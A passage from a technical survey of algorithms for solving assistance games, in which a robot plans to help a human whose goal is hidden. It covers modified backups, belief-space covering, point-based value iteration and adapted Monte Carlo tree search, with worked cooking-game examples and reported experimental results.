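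Suppose the robot starts with bread. It can treat her choosing meat or tomatoes as a request for soup, and her choosing bread or waiting as a request for a sandwich. Each recipe then has two good first actions, and the vector is about (0.973, 0.973). This is the best any plan can do at a belief of 0.5, because no reply by the robot can serve both recipes. The plan is also easier to guess, because someone who wants soup can start with meat or tomatoes, and soup needs both.

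Pruning needs more care when the human is Boltzmann-rational. Malik and colleagues prune in this version too, but their proof of optimality relies on the maximum, which can't fall when one of the human's Q-values rises, whereas a Boltzmann average can.

For example, suppose there is only one possible goal, the human has two actions, and β is 5. The good action is worth 1. After the bad action, the robot can choose between a reply worth 0.5 and a reply worth 0. If the robot is committed to the reply worth 0.5, the human takes the bad action about 8% of the time, and the plan is worth 0.96. If it is committed to the reply worth 0, she does so less than 1% of the time, and the plan is worth 0.99. Pruning deletes the reply worth 0, so it can make a solver miss the best plan, which uses that reply to deter the human from the bad action.

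Whether this matters depends on the application. A robot that replans after every action would never carry out the threat, so a human who understood the robot would ignore it. Pruning the worse reply makes sense for such a robot, even though the resulting plan is not the best one a robot could commit to in advance.

### How much time the modified backup saves

Malik and colleagues compared the two backups on cooking games with two ingredients, so each player had three actions. They measured the time each solver took to find the optimal robot policy:

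| Recipes | Standard backup | Modified backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The computer had 16 GB of memory. Adding a third recipe made the standard solver take about 90 times as long and the modified one about 1.5 times as long.

The speed-ups are larger than Theorem 2 alone suggests. With three human actions, the theorem gives a factor of 3² = 9 for two recipes and 3³ = 27 for three, but the measured ratios are about 60 and 3,500. The theorem covers one step of value iteration, and the savings can build up over several steps. Pruning probably adds to the difference, since each extra plan adds a test of its own and a comparison to each of the other plans' tests.

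Adding ingredients increased solving time more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard solver failed to finish within two hours, and the modified one took five seconds, up from a fraction of a second. The modified backup removes the decision rules, but the robot's plan must still include a reply to every human action, so the number of human actions remains in the exponent of |A^R| · k^|A^H|. Each new ingredient adds a branch to every plan, while a new recipe only makes each alpha-vector one entry longer.

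### Teams in which one player knows everything the others know

The modified backup works because the human knows everything the robot knows, as well as θ. Later research extends the idea to players who can't see the full state and to teams of more than two.

*Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) studies two players who can't see the true state, one of whom sees everything the other sees and does. It proves that the better-informed player can act optimally on a belief about the state. The other player needs a probability distribution over the beliefs its partner might hold. In an assistance game, the human knows the state and θ, so she is certain of both, and the robot's distribution over her beliefs becomes an ordinary belief about θ. If she had only noisy evidence about which meal she would enjoy, the robot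 would need the full distribution over her possible beliefs.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any number of players arranged in a chain, where each player knows everything the players below it know. Its example is a line of self-driving vehicles, each passing its data to the one behind, so the last vehicle knows the most. An assistance game is a chain of two, with the robot at the bottom and the human at the top.

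Their planner handles one round by going up the chain, picking an action for the least-informed player, then one for the next player given that choice, and so on. Players still act at the same time when they carry out the plan. Theorem 2.2 in the paper shows that the planner can choose a player's best action separately for each possible history of what that player has seen and done, without losing optimality. The reason is the same as in the cooking game, where the human's action for soup doesn't affect the sandwich term. The player at the top knows all the other players' histories, so each of its own histories contributes a separate term to the sum. The argument then continues down the chain.

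The chain structure makes the computation for one backup proportional to the number of players times the number of actions times the number of points at which a player has to choose. Without it, the standard method may have to examine a doubly exponential number of joint decision rules. The number of choice points can still grow exponentially with the number of players and rounds.

Peralez and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks with 30 rounds, using a solver that performs backups only at selected points. In a three-player game about recycling robots, one backup took 0.05 seconds with the new method, 144 seconds when listing every joint rule, and 19 seconds with mixed-integer programming, which searches the rules without listing them all. In a game about sharing a communication channel, the new method handled ten players at 140 seconds per backup. Listing the rules exceeded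 the 30-minute limit with four players, and mixed-integer programming exceeded it with five.

If a robot helps two people and each knows only her own preferences, the agents no longer form a chain in which each knows everything the next one knows. When both people are cooking, the best action for one depends on what the other would do under each preference she might have, so the planner can't choose their actions separately even if the robot's plan is fixed.

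Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, partly solve the problem for teams like this in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, presented at AAAI in 2025. Their planner chooses one player's whole decision rule at a time, and the method applies to any cooperative team. They prove that the value function is still an upper surface of linear functions, now over distributions of states and histories. A backup takes time polynomial in the size of that distribution and the number of stored vectors. But each round takes one planning step per player, and the distribution can still grow exponentially as histories get longer.

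In experiments, the planner that chose rules one player at a time matched or beat a planner that chose them together on every two-player benchmark. In a 100-round game in which two players push boxes, it scored 2,366 in an hour of computing, compared with 1,895 for the other planner. Both planners kept only one linear function per round, instead of the growing set that exact value iteration needs.

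Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, save computation in a similar way for games between two opponents. Their method evaluates each player's current policy and moves it part of the way towards an improved one, without computing the best value at every belief. It was competitive with other solvers in short games and often gave a better balance of running time and solution quality in longer ones. Its guarantees depend on the players being opponents, so they don't carry over to assistance games, where the players are partners.

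## Estimating how the cost grows before choosing a method

With pruning and the modified backup, exact value iteration solves small cooking games in a fraction of a second. To judge whether a larger game is feasible to solve, a modeller can calculate four numbers from its definition: how many beliefs the solver has to cover, how many histories can lead to them, how many plans a backup produces, and how many states the world has. These numbers grow for different reasons, so a method that limits one may not limit the others.

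### Counting beliefs

With k possible goals, a belief is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1. The last one follows from the others, so the space of beliefs has k − 1 dimensions. The simplest way to cover this space is with a grid that allows only multiples of 0.1. The number of grid points is the number of ways to divide ten tenths among k goals.

| Goals | Points with steps of 0.1 | Farthest a belief can lie from the grid | Points needed to keep that distance at 0.05 |
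|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.05 | 11 |
| 4 | 286 | 0.10 | 1,771 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 0.15 | 324,632 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.25 | about 12.6 billion |
| 20 | about 20 million | 0.50 | about 5 × 10^21 |

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same set of goals. With steps of 0.1, the grid becomes less accurate as goals are added. If twenty goals are equally likely, each has probability 0.05, but the nearest grid points assign 0.1 to ten of them and 0 to the rest. The grid has 20 million points, and none is close to the robot's starting belief. The last column is therefore a better guide to how much computation is needed.

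This is the curse of dimensionality. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) describe it as one of two main obstacles to planning under uncertainty, along with the number of possible future beliefs. Both obstacles are worse in the problems they study, where agents also hold beliefs about each other's beliefs.

How fine the grid must be depends on the rewards. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, study an agent that knows it is in one of finitely many possible worlds but not which one. They prove that if the reward in each round is between 0 and 1, replacing every belief with one at most δ away changes the value in round h of H by at most 2δ(H − h)(H − h + 1). For the first of ten rounds and a δ of 0.05, this bound is 9, which is almost useless because the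 total reward over the whole game is at most 10.

Rounding beliefs causes smaller errors in the cooking game because the total reward is at most 1. Every entry of an alpha-vector is then between 0 and 1, so moving a belief by 0.05 changes its exact value by at most 0.05. Rounding can add an error of that size in each round. A coarse grid is therefore reasonable for a short game with a few recipes, but not for a long one that gives a reward in every round.

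### Counting histories, plans and states

A solver can avoid the grid by considering only beliefs the robot could reach, but each history of actions can lead to a different belief. The cooking game has 16 joint actions per round, so there are 256 histories after two rounds, about a million after five and about a trillion after ten. Random events in the world multiply these numbers further. If the robot's plan is fixed, only the human's actions create new histories, but four actions per round still give about a million after ten rounds. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives this bound as the number of observations raised to the power of the number of rounds, and calls the problem by its common name, the curse of history.

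A grid suits a long game with two recipes because the size of the grid doesn't depend on the number of rounds. For a two-round game with hundreds of recipes, a search through histories works well, since the number of histories doesn't depend on the number of goals.

Plans multiply faster than either, because each backup can turn |Γ| plans into |A^R| · |Γ|^|A^H|. With three actions per player and no pruning, the numbers are:

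| Rounds left | Modified backup | Coordinator's actions, two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 81 | 531,441 |
| 3 | 1,594,323 | about 4 × 10^18 |

A fourth round would bring even the modified backup's total to about 10^19. Pruning can greatly reduce these numbers, as it did when it left six of the 1,024 two-round cooking plans, but its effect is hard to predict from the game's definition. The practical way to measure it is to run the last two or three backups and count the plans that survive.

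The fourth number, the size of the world, matters even when the robot knows the goal. In a kitchen with n ingredients, two players can prepare up to 2t units in t rounds, so the number of possible kitchen states is the binomial coefficient "2t + n choose n". Three ingredients and two rounds give 35 states, and six ingredients and ten rounds give 230,230. Malik and colleagues report solving one version of their game with about 10^10 states. At eight bytes per entry, a single alpha-vector for that game would take up 80 GB, so a solver would need to avoid storing a value for every state.

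### Why one round is already hard

A more clever backup is unlikely to remove the human's actions from the exponent, because choosing good replies to those actions is hard even in a one-round game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show this hardness with games in which the human's actions only send a signal.

For example, suppose the human wants one of six recipes. She can raise a red card or a blue card, and the robot then brings her one of three baskets of ingredients:

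| Basket | Recipes it suits |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

The human has two cards, so the robot can use only two of the baskets. The human looks up her recipe and raises the card for a basket that suits it. Baskets B and C together serve all six recipes. A planner that picks A first, because it suits the most recipes, can serve only five.

Choosing the baskets is an instance of the maximum-coverage problem, where the aim is to pick a fixed number of sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn any such problem into an assistance game. The elements become goals, the sets become robot replies, and the number of sets to pick becomes the number of human actions. With 100 baskets and ten signals, there are about 17 trillion selections to compare.

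Maximum coverage is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage. Both results therefore apply to assistance games, even when one planner chooses both players' policies, every reward is 0 or 1, and there is nothing to learn. This explains the 63% limit mentioned earlier for planners in repeated games.

Reaching 63% is feasible because the planner only has to search over sets of replies, and the human's best actions follow from each set as in the modified backup. The value of a set is submodular, which means an extra reply helps less when the set already contains more replies. Adding basket C to B increases the number of recipes served from three to six, but adding it to A and B increases it only from five to six.

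Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property to solve an easier version of the problem, in which the planner can give fractional weights to several replies to the same signal. They then randomly round the weights so that each signal has one reply. On average, the rounded solution keeps at least 63% of the easier problem's value. This is a worst-case guarantee, and much better results are possible in many games. In the basket game, even the planner that starts with A achieves five sixths of the best score.

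### Learning a code by playing repeatedly

The same paper's repeated game lasts T rounds. The human's preference can change, and the players start without an agreed code. The robot sees the human's action and the reward for its own reply, but not what any other reply would have earned. The players' regret is 63% of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned, minus what they earned.

In the first method, the human runs the planning algorithm on the preferences she has had so far and plays her half of the resulting plan. The robot runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action to find the best reply. Whenever the human's policy changes, the robot has to relearn some of its replies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore combine a planner that rarely changes its policy with a robot that adapts quickly. They prove that regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(3/4),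 apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The second method assumes that the players share a random string of actions and a code for the robot's policies. When the planner switches to a new policy, the human plays the string as an alert and then sends the code for the robot's half of that policy. With four actions per player and a million rounds, this takes 24 actions per switch. Regret over T rounds then grows like √T, so halving the average loss takes about four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

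These results prove that efficient learning is possible, but they give little indication of how soon it would work in a kitchen. If each player has four actions and the unstated constant in the T^(3/4) bound is 1, the bound exceeds the total available reward until the players have completed tens of billions of rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. The human also has to run a planning algorithm, which few people would do while cooking.

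The guarantees require that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on the players' choices. An opponent who can pick each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can exploit the players' independent randomisation. With six preferences and five signals, the opponent can make them score at least a third of a point less per round, on average, than the best fixed joint policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of long interactions under one fixed preference, which is the original assistance game.

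### When help is safe to ignore

A planner that treats the human as part of the environment avoids having to agree on a code, but solving hidden-goal MDPs is still PSPACE-complete. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) looks for restrictions that make them easier to solve. In its helper-action MDPs, the person can reach her goal without the assistant. Each of her actions has a matching helper action, such as opening a door before she walks through it. If the help suits her goal, she accepts it and the assistant gets a reward of 1. If not, she ignores it without penalty.

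These restrictions alone don't lower the worst-case complexity:

| Person | World | Objective | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows any fixed policy | no randomness | highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| accepts suitable help | random | highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| accepts suitable help and has a bounded number of good actions | no randomness | fewest rejected offers in the worst case | NP-complete |
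| accepts suitable help and has one good action per state and goal | no randomness | fewest rejected offers in the worst case | polynomial time |

A simple rule nevertheless works well in all helper-action MDPs. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still possible and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Whenever the person rejects an offer, the total prior probability of the remaining goals falls by at least half. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the person can reject at most ten offers, however long the task. In general, the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the prior, which measures uncertainty about the goal in bits. For some tasks with 1,024 goals, any assistant will be rejected at least five times on average, so no method can do much better in every case.

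Because the limit is logarithmic, even 10^400 equally likely goals would allow only about 1,330 rejections. But the guarantee requires that wrong help does no harm. Suggesting a folder on a computer meets this condition because the user can ignore it. The cooking game doesn't, because nobody can remove a wrong ingredient.

### What makes many games easier

In an assistance game, unlike in a general POMDP, the goal stays fixed, both players see the world, and the human's actions can rule out goals.

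When the human's goal is fixed, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by one likelihood per action and the product is the same in any order. If her action probabilities depend only on her goal, ten actions of four kinds can form 1,048,576 sequences but lead to at most 286 beliefs. The reduction is smaller in the cooking game, where the probabilities also depend on what is in the kitchen.

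Evidence about a fixed goal can also accumulate until no uncertainty remains. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the first round by which the agent is guaranteed to know which world it is in, whatever actions it has taken. From then on, the solver only has to solve one ordinary MDP per goal. If the human's first action always reveals her recipe, the solver has to consider uncertain beliefs only in the first round.

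A Boltzmann-rational human's actions always leave the robot some doubt about her goal, so the game has no finite information horizon. Arumugam and Singh therefore treat a nearly certain belief as certain. This shortens the calculation, but if the threshold for certainty is too low, the robot may settle on the wrong goal too early.

The number of beliefs falls much more when the robot can see the world. With 35 kitchens and six recipes, a general POMDP solver would treat all 210 combinations as hidden states and need a belief with 209 dimensions. Because the robot can see the kitchen, it needs only 35 belief spaces with five dimensions each. Malik and colleagues point out that solvers can exploit this property, called mixed observability, together with the modified backup.

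Hsu, Lee and Rong use this idea in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* to explain why a benchmark called Tag was easier than expected. In Tag, a robot chases a target it usually can't see. The problem has 870 states, and researchers first considered it a challenge for fast solvers, but two years later a new algorithm found an approximate solution in less than a minute. The robot always knows its own position, so the beliefs it can reach behave more like a collection of 29-dimensional spaces than one 870-dimensional space.

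Hsu and colleagues measure difficulty by the covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that can cover the reachable beliefs. They prove that a solver can approximate the value of the starting belief in time polynomial in this number. Their algorithm searches through possible futures. When it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses that belief's value instead of searching further.

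The guarantee requires a very small radius. With a discount of 0.95 and rewards of up to 1 per round, the total discounted reward is at most 20. To guarantee an error of no more than 1, the algorithm must search 72 rounds ahead and can reuse one belief's value for another only if the absolute differences between their probabilities add up to less than about 0.0013. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing games than for choosing settings.

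The comparison has some experimental support. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that on several small benchmarks, the covering number was a far better measure of difficulty than the number of states. In *Adaptive Belief Discretization for POMDP Planning*, Grover and Dimitrakakis (2021) relate the covering number to the POMDP's parameters and use this to calculate how much memory a planner needs for a given error. More recently, *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) uses covering numbers to describe the size of the reachable belief space, and *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) uses covers to study how much recorded data a learner needs to evaluate a policy it didn't follow.

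A modeller can estimate the covering number by simulating the game many times with varied robot actions and keeping each belief that is farther than a chosen distance from every belief already kept. If the number of kept beliefs levels off, the reachable space is probably small enough for a method that plans at selected beliefs. If the number keeps rising, the chosen distance is too small or the space is too large. Simulations can miss rare beliefs, so the estimate may be too low.

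It would be even better to cover only the beliefs that an optimal robot would reach, since there may be far fewer of them. Hsu and colleagues prove that a solver given a suitable cover of these beliefs can find a good approximation in polynomial time. If the solver isn't given one, the problem is NP-hard even when a small cover exists. Because the right beliefs are hard to find, practical solvers use heuristics to choose them.

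### A worked estimate

Suppose two players cook for five rounds with three ingredients, and the human wants one of six recipes. Each player has four actions. A grid accurate to 0.05 needs 324,632 beliefs, and there are about a million possible histories. Without pruning, the modified backup would produce about 10^205 plans for the first round. These figures make the game look far too large to solve exactly.

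But if the human follows the coordinator's decision rules without mistakes, the belief is always the prior restricted to the recipes that her actions haven't ruled out. With six recipes, there are therefore at most 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible beliefs, one for each non-empty subset. This limit holds however long the game lasts, and even if the kitchen changes at random, because both players see those changes. *Contributions on complexity bounds for Deterministic Partially Observed Markov Decision Process* (2023) discusses a related general result that the number of reachable beliefs is finite, even over an infinite horizon, if neither the transitions nor the observations are random.

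The coordinator can then solve the game by ordinary dynamic programming over kitchens and subsets of recipes. Over the five rounds, the players have to act at 295 combinations of round and kitchen. With m recipes remaining, only 4^m decision rules differ meaningfully, which makes 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 rules across all the subsets. Including the four robot actions gives about 18 million options (295 × 15,624 × 4), which an ordinary computer can evaluate quickly.

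With 20 recipes, the same method would have to evaluate about 10^17 options. It also fails if the human sometimes makes mistakes, because then no action rules out a recipe, and there can be many more than 63 possible beliefs. The solver then has to work with a selection of beliefs or a sample of possible futures.

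## Planning from selected beliefs or sampled futures

Solvers avoid covering the whole belief space in three main ways. A grid solver stores values at evenly spaced beliefs, a point-based solver stores plans that are good at selected beliefs, and a tree search simulates possible futures from the robot's current belief. Researchers have applied all three to assistance games.

### A fixed grid of beliefs

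Fisac and colleagues used a grid to solve a game with a Boltzmann-rational human who plans around what the robot will learn. In their version she sees the robot's action before she chooses her own. Her policy and the robot's new belief are

π_H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) · b(θ)

The robot picks the action with the highest expected Q under its belief. The Q-values come from a Bellman equation:

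Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) = R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ · E[ Q(s′, b′, next actions; θ) ]

Here E averages over the next state and the human's next action. Because b′ and Q depend on each other, at each step the solver searches for a fixed point, a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once. This human is pedagogic because she takes into account what the robot will learn from her actions. The robot is pragmatic because it interprets her actions on the assumption that she does so.

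Fisac and colleagues give an example in which the human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Suppose that β is 5, both objects are equally likely, and the robot first guesses that she presses the matching button with probability 0.6. After a blue press, the robot believes with probability 0.6 that she wants the blue object, so it fetches that one. Pressing the matching button is then worth 1 to her and pressing the other is worth 0, so she presses the matching one with probability 0.993. The robot updates its guess to 0.993 and still fetches the matching object, so this is a fixed point. If the first guess had been 0.4, both players would have ended up using the opposite code. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that fixed points need not be unique and leave the choice between them to future research.

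Their test problem, ChefWorld, has spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In the example solved on the grid, the human wants soup and the robot starts out believing she wants salad. She waits in the second turn. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, and the pair complete it. A literal robot, which assumes she acts as though it already knew the recipe, fails after seeing the same actions.

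The grid handled only this two-recipe example. For four recipes, Fisac and colleagues switched to a modified form of POMDP value iteration, which gave these probabilities of success:

| Human | Literal robot, human ignores its learning | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Teaching helps little when the human makes many mistakes, but at β = 2.5 the pragmatic robot does about as well as a literal robot paired with a perfectly rational human.

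A grid needs many points when there are many goals, and interpolating between those points can also give the wrong value. In the kitchen with one meat, one bread and one round left, the value is the larger of b and 1 − b. If the grid has points only at b = 0 and b = 1, both have value 1, so a straight line between them gives 1 at b = 0.5, where the true value is 0.5. Adding a grid point at 0.5 would fix this case, but we don't know in advance where the value function bends.

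The values for a single recipe are harder to interpolate because they can jump as the belief changes. If the human wants soup, this kitchen is worth 1 when b is below 0.5, because the robot adds tomatoes, and 0 when b is above 0.5, because the robot waits. Interpolating across the jump produces values that no robot action achieves. The pedagogic human uses these values to choose her actions, so an error in them also changes how the robot should interpret what she does.

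### Point-based value iteration

A point-based solver stores alpha-vectors instead of single values. In the same kitchen, backups at b = 0 and b = 1 find the plans to add tomatoes and to wait. Their two lines give the exact value at every belief, so two points are enough where the grid was off by 0.5.

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe the standard method, point-based value iteration (PBVI). It alternates between backups, which improve the plans for a set of beliefs, and expansions, which add beliefs to the set. If the human follows a fixed policy, a backup at belief b goes as follows:

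1. For each robot action and each human action, compute the belief that would follow, and pick the stored vector with the highest value there.
2. For each robot action, combine the picked vectors into the vector of a new plan.
3. Keep the plan with the highest value at b.

With four actions per player and ten stored vectors, an exact backup builds 4 × 10⁴ = 40,000 plans. The point-based backup compares 4 × 4 × 10 = 160 options at each belief and keeps one vector per belief, so there are never more vectors than beliefs, however many rounds the game has. If the solver starts from the lowest possible values, its estimate never exceeds what the robot can achieve.

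Pineau and colleagues compare five rules for expanding the set of beliefs. Picking beliefs uniformly at random works reasonably well with fewer than about 20 states but poorly with 100 or more. The other rules simulate a step of the game from beliefs already in the set, so they add only beliefs the robot can reach. One of these tries every robot action and keeps the resulting belief that lies farthest from the set. Suppose the set contains only b = 0.5. After some robot actions, the simulated human prepares bread, which raises b to 0.6. After another, the human prepares tomatoes, which lowers b to 0. If we compare only beliefs about the recipe, the solver keeps 0, which is farther from 0.5. The most successful rule also weighs each candidate by how likely the robot is to reach it and how large the error there could be.

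Malik and colleagues use the farthest-belief rule in their version for assistance games, and they carry over the error bound of the original. For a set of beliefs B, the error is at most

(R_max − R_min) · ε_B / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and ε_B is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the set, adding up the absolute differences in probability.

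Suppose there are two recipes, rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95, and the set contains every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. A belief of 0.55 differs from its nearest neighbour by 0.05 in the probability of each recipe, so ε_B is 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40, while the total reward in the cooking game is at most 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the solver would need 4,001 evenly spaced beliefs, although two can be enough, as in the kitchen above.

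The bound is loose because its proof makes two worst-case assumptions. It allows two plans to differ by the largest total reward any game with these rewards could give, which gives one factor of 1 / (1 − γ). It also assumes that the worst error recurs at every backup, which gives the second. Peralez and colleagues prove a version for a fixed number of rounds. For a two-round game with the same numbers, that bound is 0.58, which is tighter but still large when a meal is worth 1.

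The bound also improves with even coverage, which practical solvers don't aim for. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) makes this point and adds that many fast approximate updates often produce a more useful value function than a few exact ones. The bound is best read as a proof that the method converges as the beliefs become denser, and it is a poor guide to how many beliefs a particular game needs.

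### Choosing the robot's replies together

Step 1 of the backup picks the robot's reply to each human action separately. This works if the human's policy is fixed, because the policy determines what each action implies about θ. But a human who anticipates the robot's replies compares all her actions before choosing, and the value of each depends on the reply it would get. Changing the robot's reply to her preparing bread can therefore change which values of θ lead her to prepare tomatoes.

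Malik and colleagues' adapted PBVI formula doesn't account for this. It takes the maximum over stored vectors separately for each human action, and computes the probability of that action from only the vector being considered. In the basket game from the previous section, basket A suits four of the six recipes, while B and C suit three each. If all six are equally likely, A is the best reply to either card on its own. The robot then always brings A, whereas bringing B for one card and C for the other would serve all six recipes.

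Their proof of the error bound doesn't remove the difficulty, because it treats the later plan as a given part of the state, whereas the backup has to choose that plan.

With few human actions, a solver can try every combination of replies. Ten vectors and four human actions give 10,000 combinations for each robot action, and eight human actions give 100 million. A faster method improves one reply at a time while holding the others fixed. Starting from A for both cards, it changes one reply to B, raising the total to five recipes, and then the other to C, raising it to six. This method can't always find the best combination quickly, because choosing the replies is NP-hard even in one round.

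*A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (Tang, Nayyar and Jain, 2023) solves the coordinator's problem more systematically. Its solver splits each round into stages. The coordinator chooses one player's decision rule, then the other's, and then the players act and the coordinator sees the outcome. In an assistance game, the belief after the second stage is a joint distribution over the recipe and the human's action. The solver can then choose the reply to each action separately, because it has already fixed which recipes lead to that action. To improve the human's decision rule, it holds the replies fixed and chooses the best action for each recipe, as in the modified backup.

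Finding the decision rules worth exploring is the hard part. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value and explores where the upper bound is most promising. Updating the lower bound takes polynomial time, but updating the upper bound requires solving a bilinear program, which optimises over two groups of variables and is linear in each group when the other is fixed. Such programs are NP-hard in general.

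In return, the user learns how far the current plan can be from the optimum, which is much more informative than the distance-based bound. On a two-agent benchmark with two doors and about 4.8 million joint decision rules, Tang and colleagues reduced the gap between the bounds to less than 0.01 in 56 seconds with a discount of 0.9. With three doors and about 4.5 × 10^15 rules, this took almost 18 hours, though the plan was fairly good after three hours. With three doors and a discount of 0.99, the bounds were still 76 and 222 after a day. A standard solver, HSVI2, needed more than an hour just to initialise on a problem with 4,096 rules.

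### Monte Carlo tree search

POMCP, the tree search that Malik and colleagues adapted, plans during the game. It starts from the robot's current belief and builds a tree of histories by simulating one possible future at a time. In the adapted version, each simulation goes through these steps:

1. Draw a reward parameter θ from the belief.
2. Choose the robot action with the highest score, V(h a^R) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(h a^R)).
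3. Choose the human's action from her estimated values for this θ.
4. Simulate the next state and repeat from step 2. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, finish the game with random actions.
5. Go back up the tree and update the average result of every action taken.

In the score, V(h a^R) is the average result of action a^R after history h, N counts visits, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose a history has 100 visits and c is 1. One action averages 0.6 over 50 tries and another averages 0.5 over 4. Their scores are about 0.90 and 1.57, so the search tries the second action again. If that simulation succeeds, the second action's average rises to 0.6.

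When planning time runs out, the robot takes the action with the highest average result, observes what the human actually does, and continues planning from the matching branch. The tree grows mostly where results look good. The solver needs only a simulator, not a table of every transition.

In the coordinator's problem, standard POMCP needs a separate branch for every pair of a decision rule and a robot action. The adapted version instead keeps an average for each θ and each human action. With six recipes and four human actions, it keeps 24 averages after each robot action, whereas the coordinator would choose among 4,096 decision rules. The search picks the human's action using these averages plus an exploration bonus like the robot's. Its prediction of what she would do improves as the averages improve.

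### What the convergence theorem leaves out

Malik and colleagues prove that with "suitable exploration" the estimated value V(h) converges to the optimal value as the number of visits N(h) approaches infinity, with an average error of order log N(h) / N(h). They argue that the search tries each of the human's actions infinitely often, so the estimated values of her actions become correct. Her behaviour is then fixed, which makes the game an ordinary POMDP, so the existing convergence theorem for POMCP applies.

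The theorem has no stated constant, so a user can't use it to work out how many simulations are enough. It also doesn't cover the period when the human's simulated policy is still changing. Results from that period remain in the robot's averages, and the reward parameters sampled during it remain in the beliefs stored in the tree.

The argument has another gap. The human's correct values depend on the robot's replies, which the same search is still learning, and those replies depend on her policy. Even if each player responds well to the other, they can settle on an inferior pair of policies, as when the robot always makes soup. Exploration may prevent this, but the proof doesn't establish how much is needed.

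The POMCP theorem relies on an analysis of UCT, the tree search with a logarithmic exploration bonus. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, 2019) points out that the original proof was incomplete and obtains guarantees for finite numbers of simulations by using a polynomial bonus instead. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports that this analysis covered problems with deterministic transitions and that later work extended it to random ones. Both analyses concern a single planner in a fixed problem, so neither covers a simulated human who changes her policy during the search.

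Tree search can do worse than a simple rule when it runs too few simulations. In a related problem, from *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025), an observer moves around a grid to work out which of three goals another agent is heading for. With 100 iterations per decision, the search looked only about four steps ahead on a 20 × 20 grid. When the agent started nearby, tree search identified the goal in 86% of trials, compared with 80% for a greedy rule that moved the observer towards the agent's most likely position. When the agent started far away, tree search identified the goal in 30% of trials and the greedy rule in 60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search failed to reach the rare moments when the observer sees the agent, which provide most of the reward.

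### The 2018 experiments

Malik and colleagues compared the standard and adapted versions of both solvers on the cooking game. They gave PBVI an hour of computing time and POMCP 30,000 simulations.

| Solver and game | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| PBVI, 3 or 4 ingredients | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| PBVI, 5 ingredients | 0 | 0.9025 |
| PBVI, 4 recipes | 0.451 | 0.679 |
| POMCP, 4 recipes and 4 ingredients | 0.429 ± 0.183 | 0.631 ± 0.221 |

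The adapted PBVI also reached the maximum of 0.9025 with six and seven ingredients. Its printed formula may do little harm in such games. For instance, in the two-recipe game with three ingredients, a robot that starts with meat has a real choice of reply only if the human prepares bread. With four recipes, the two PBVI scores are half and about three quarters of the maximum, as would be expected if the pairs could make two of the four meals in the first case and three in the second.

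The tree-search comparison also included FV-POMCP, a method for teams whose members can see each other's actions, which scored 0.511 ± 0.124 with four recipes. The three methods' ranges overlap, so this result alone is modest evidence for the adapted version. Its advantage is clearer with more ingredients. In games with two recipes, standard POMCP did poorly beyond four ingredients, FV-POMCP worked with more but gave erratic results, and only the adapted search solved the games with six and seven ingredients.

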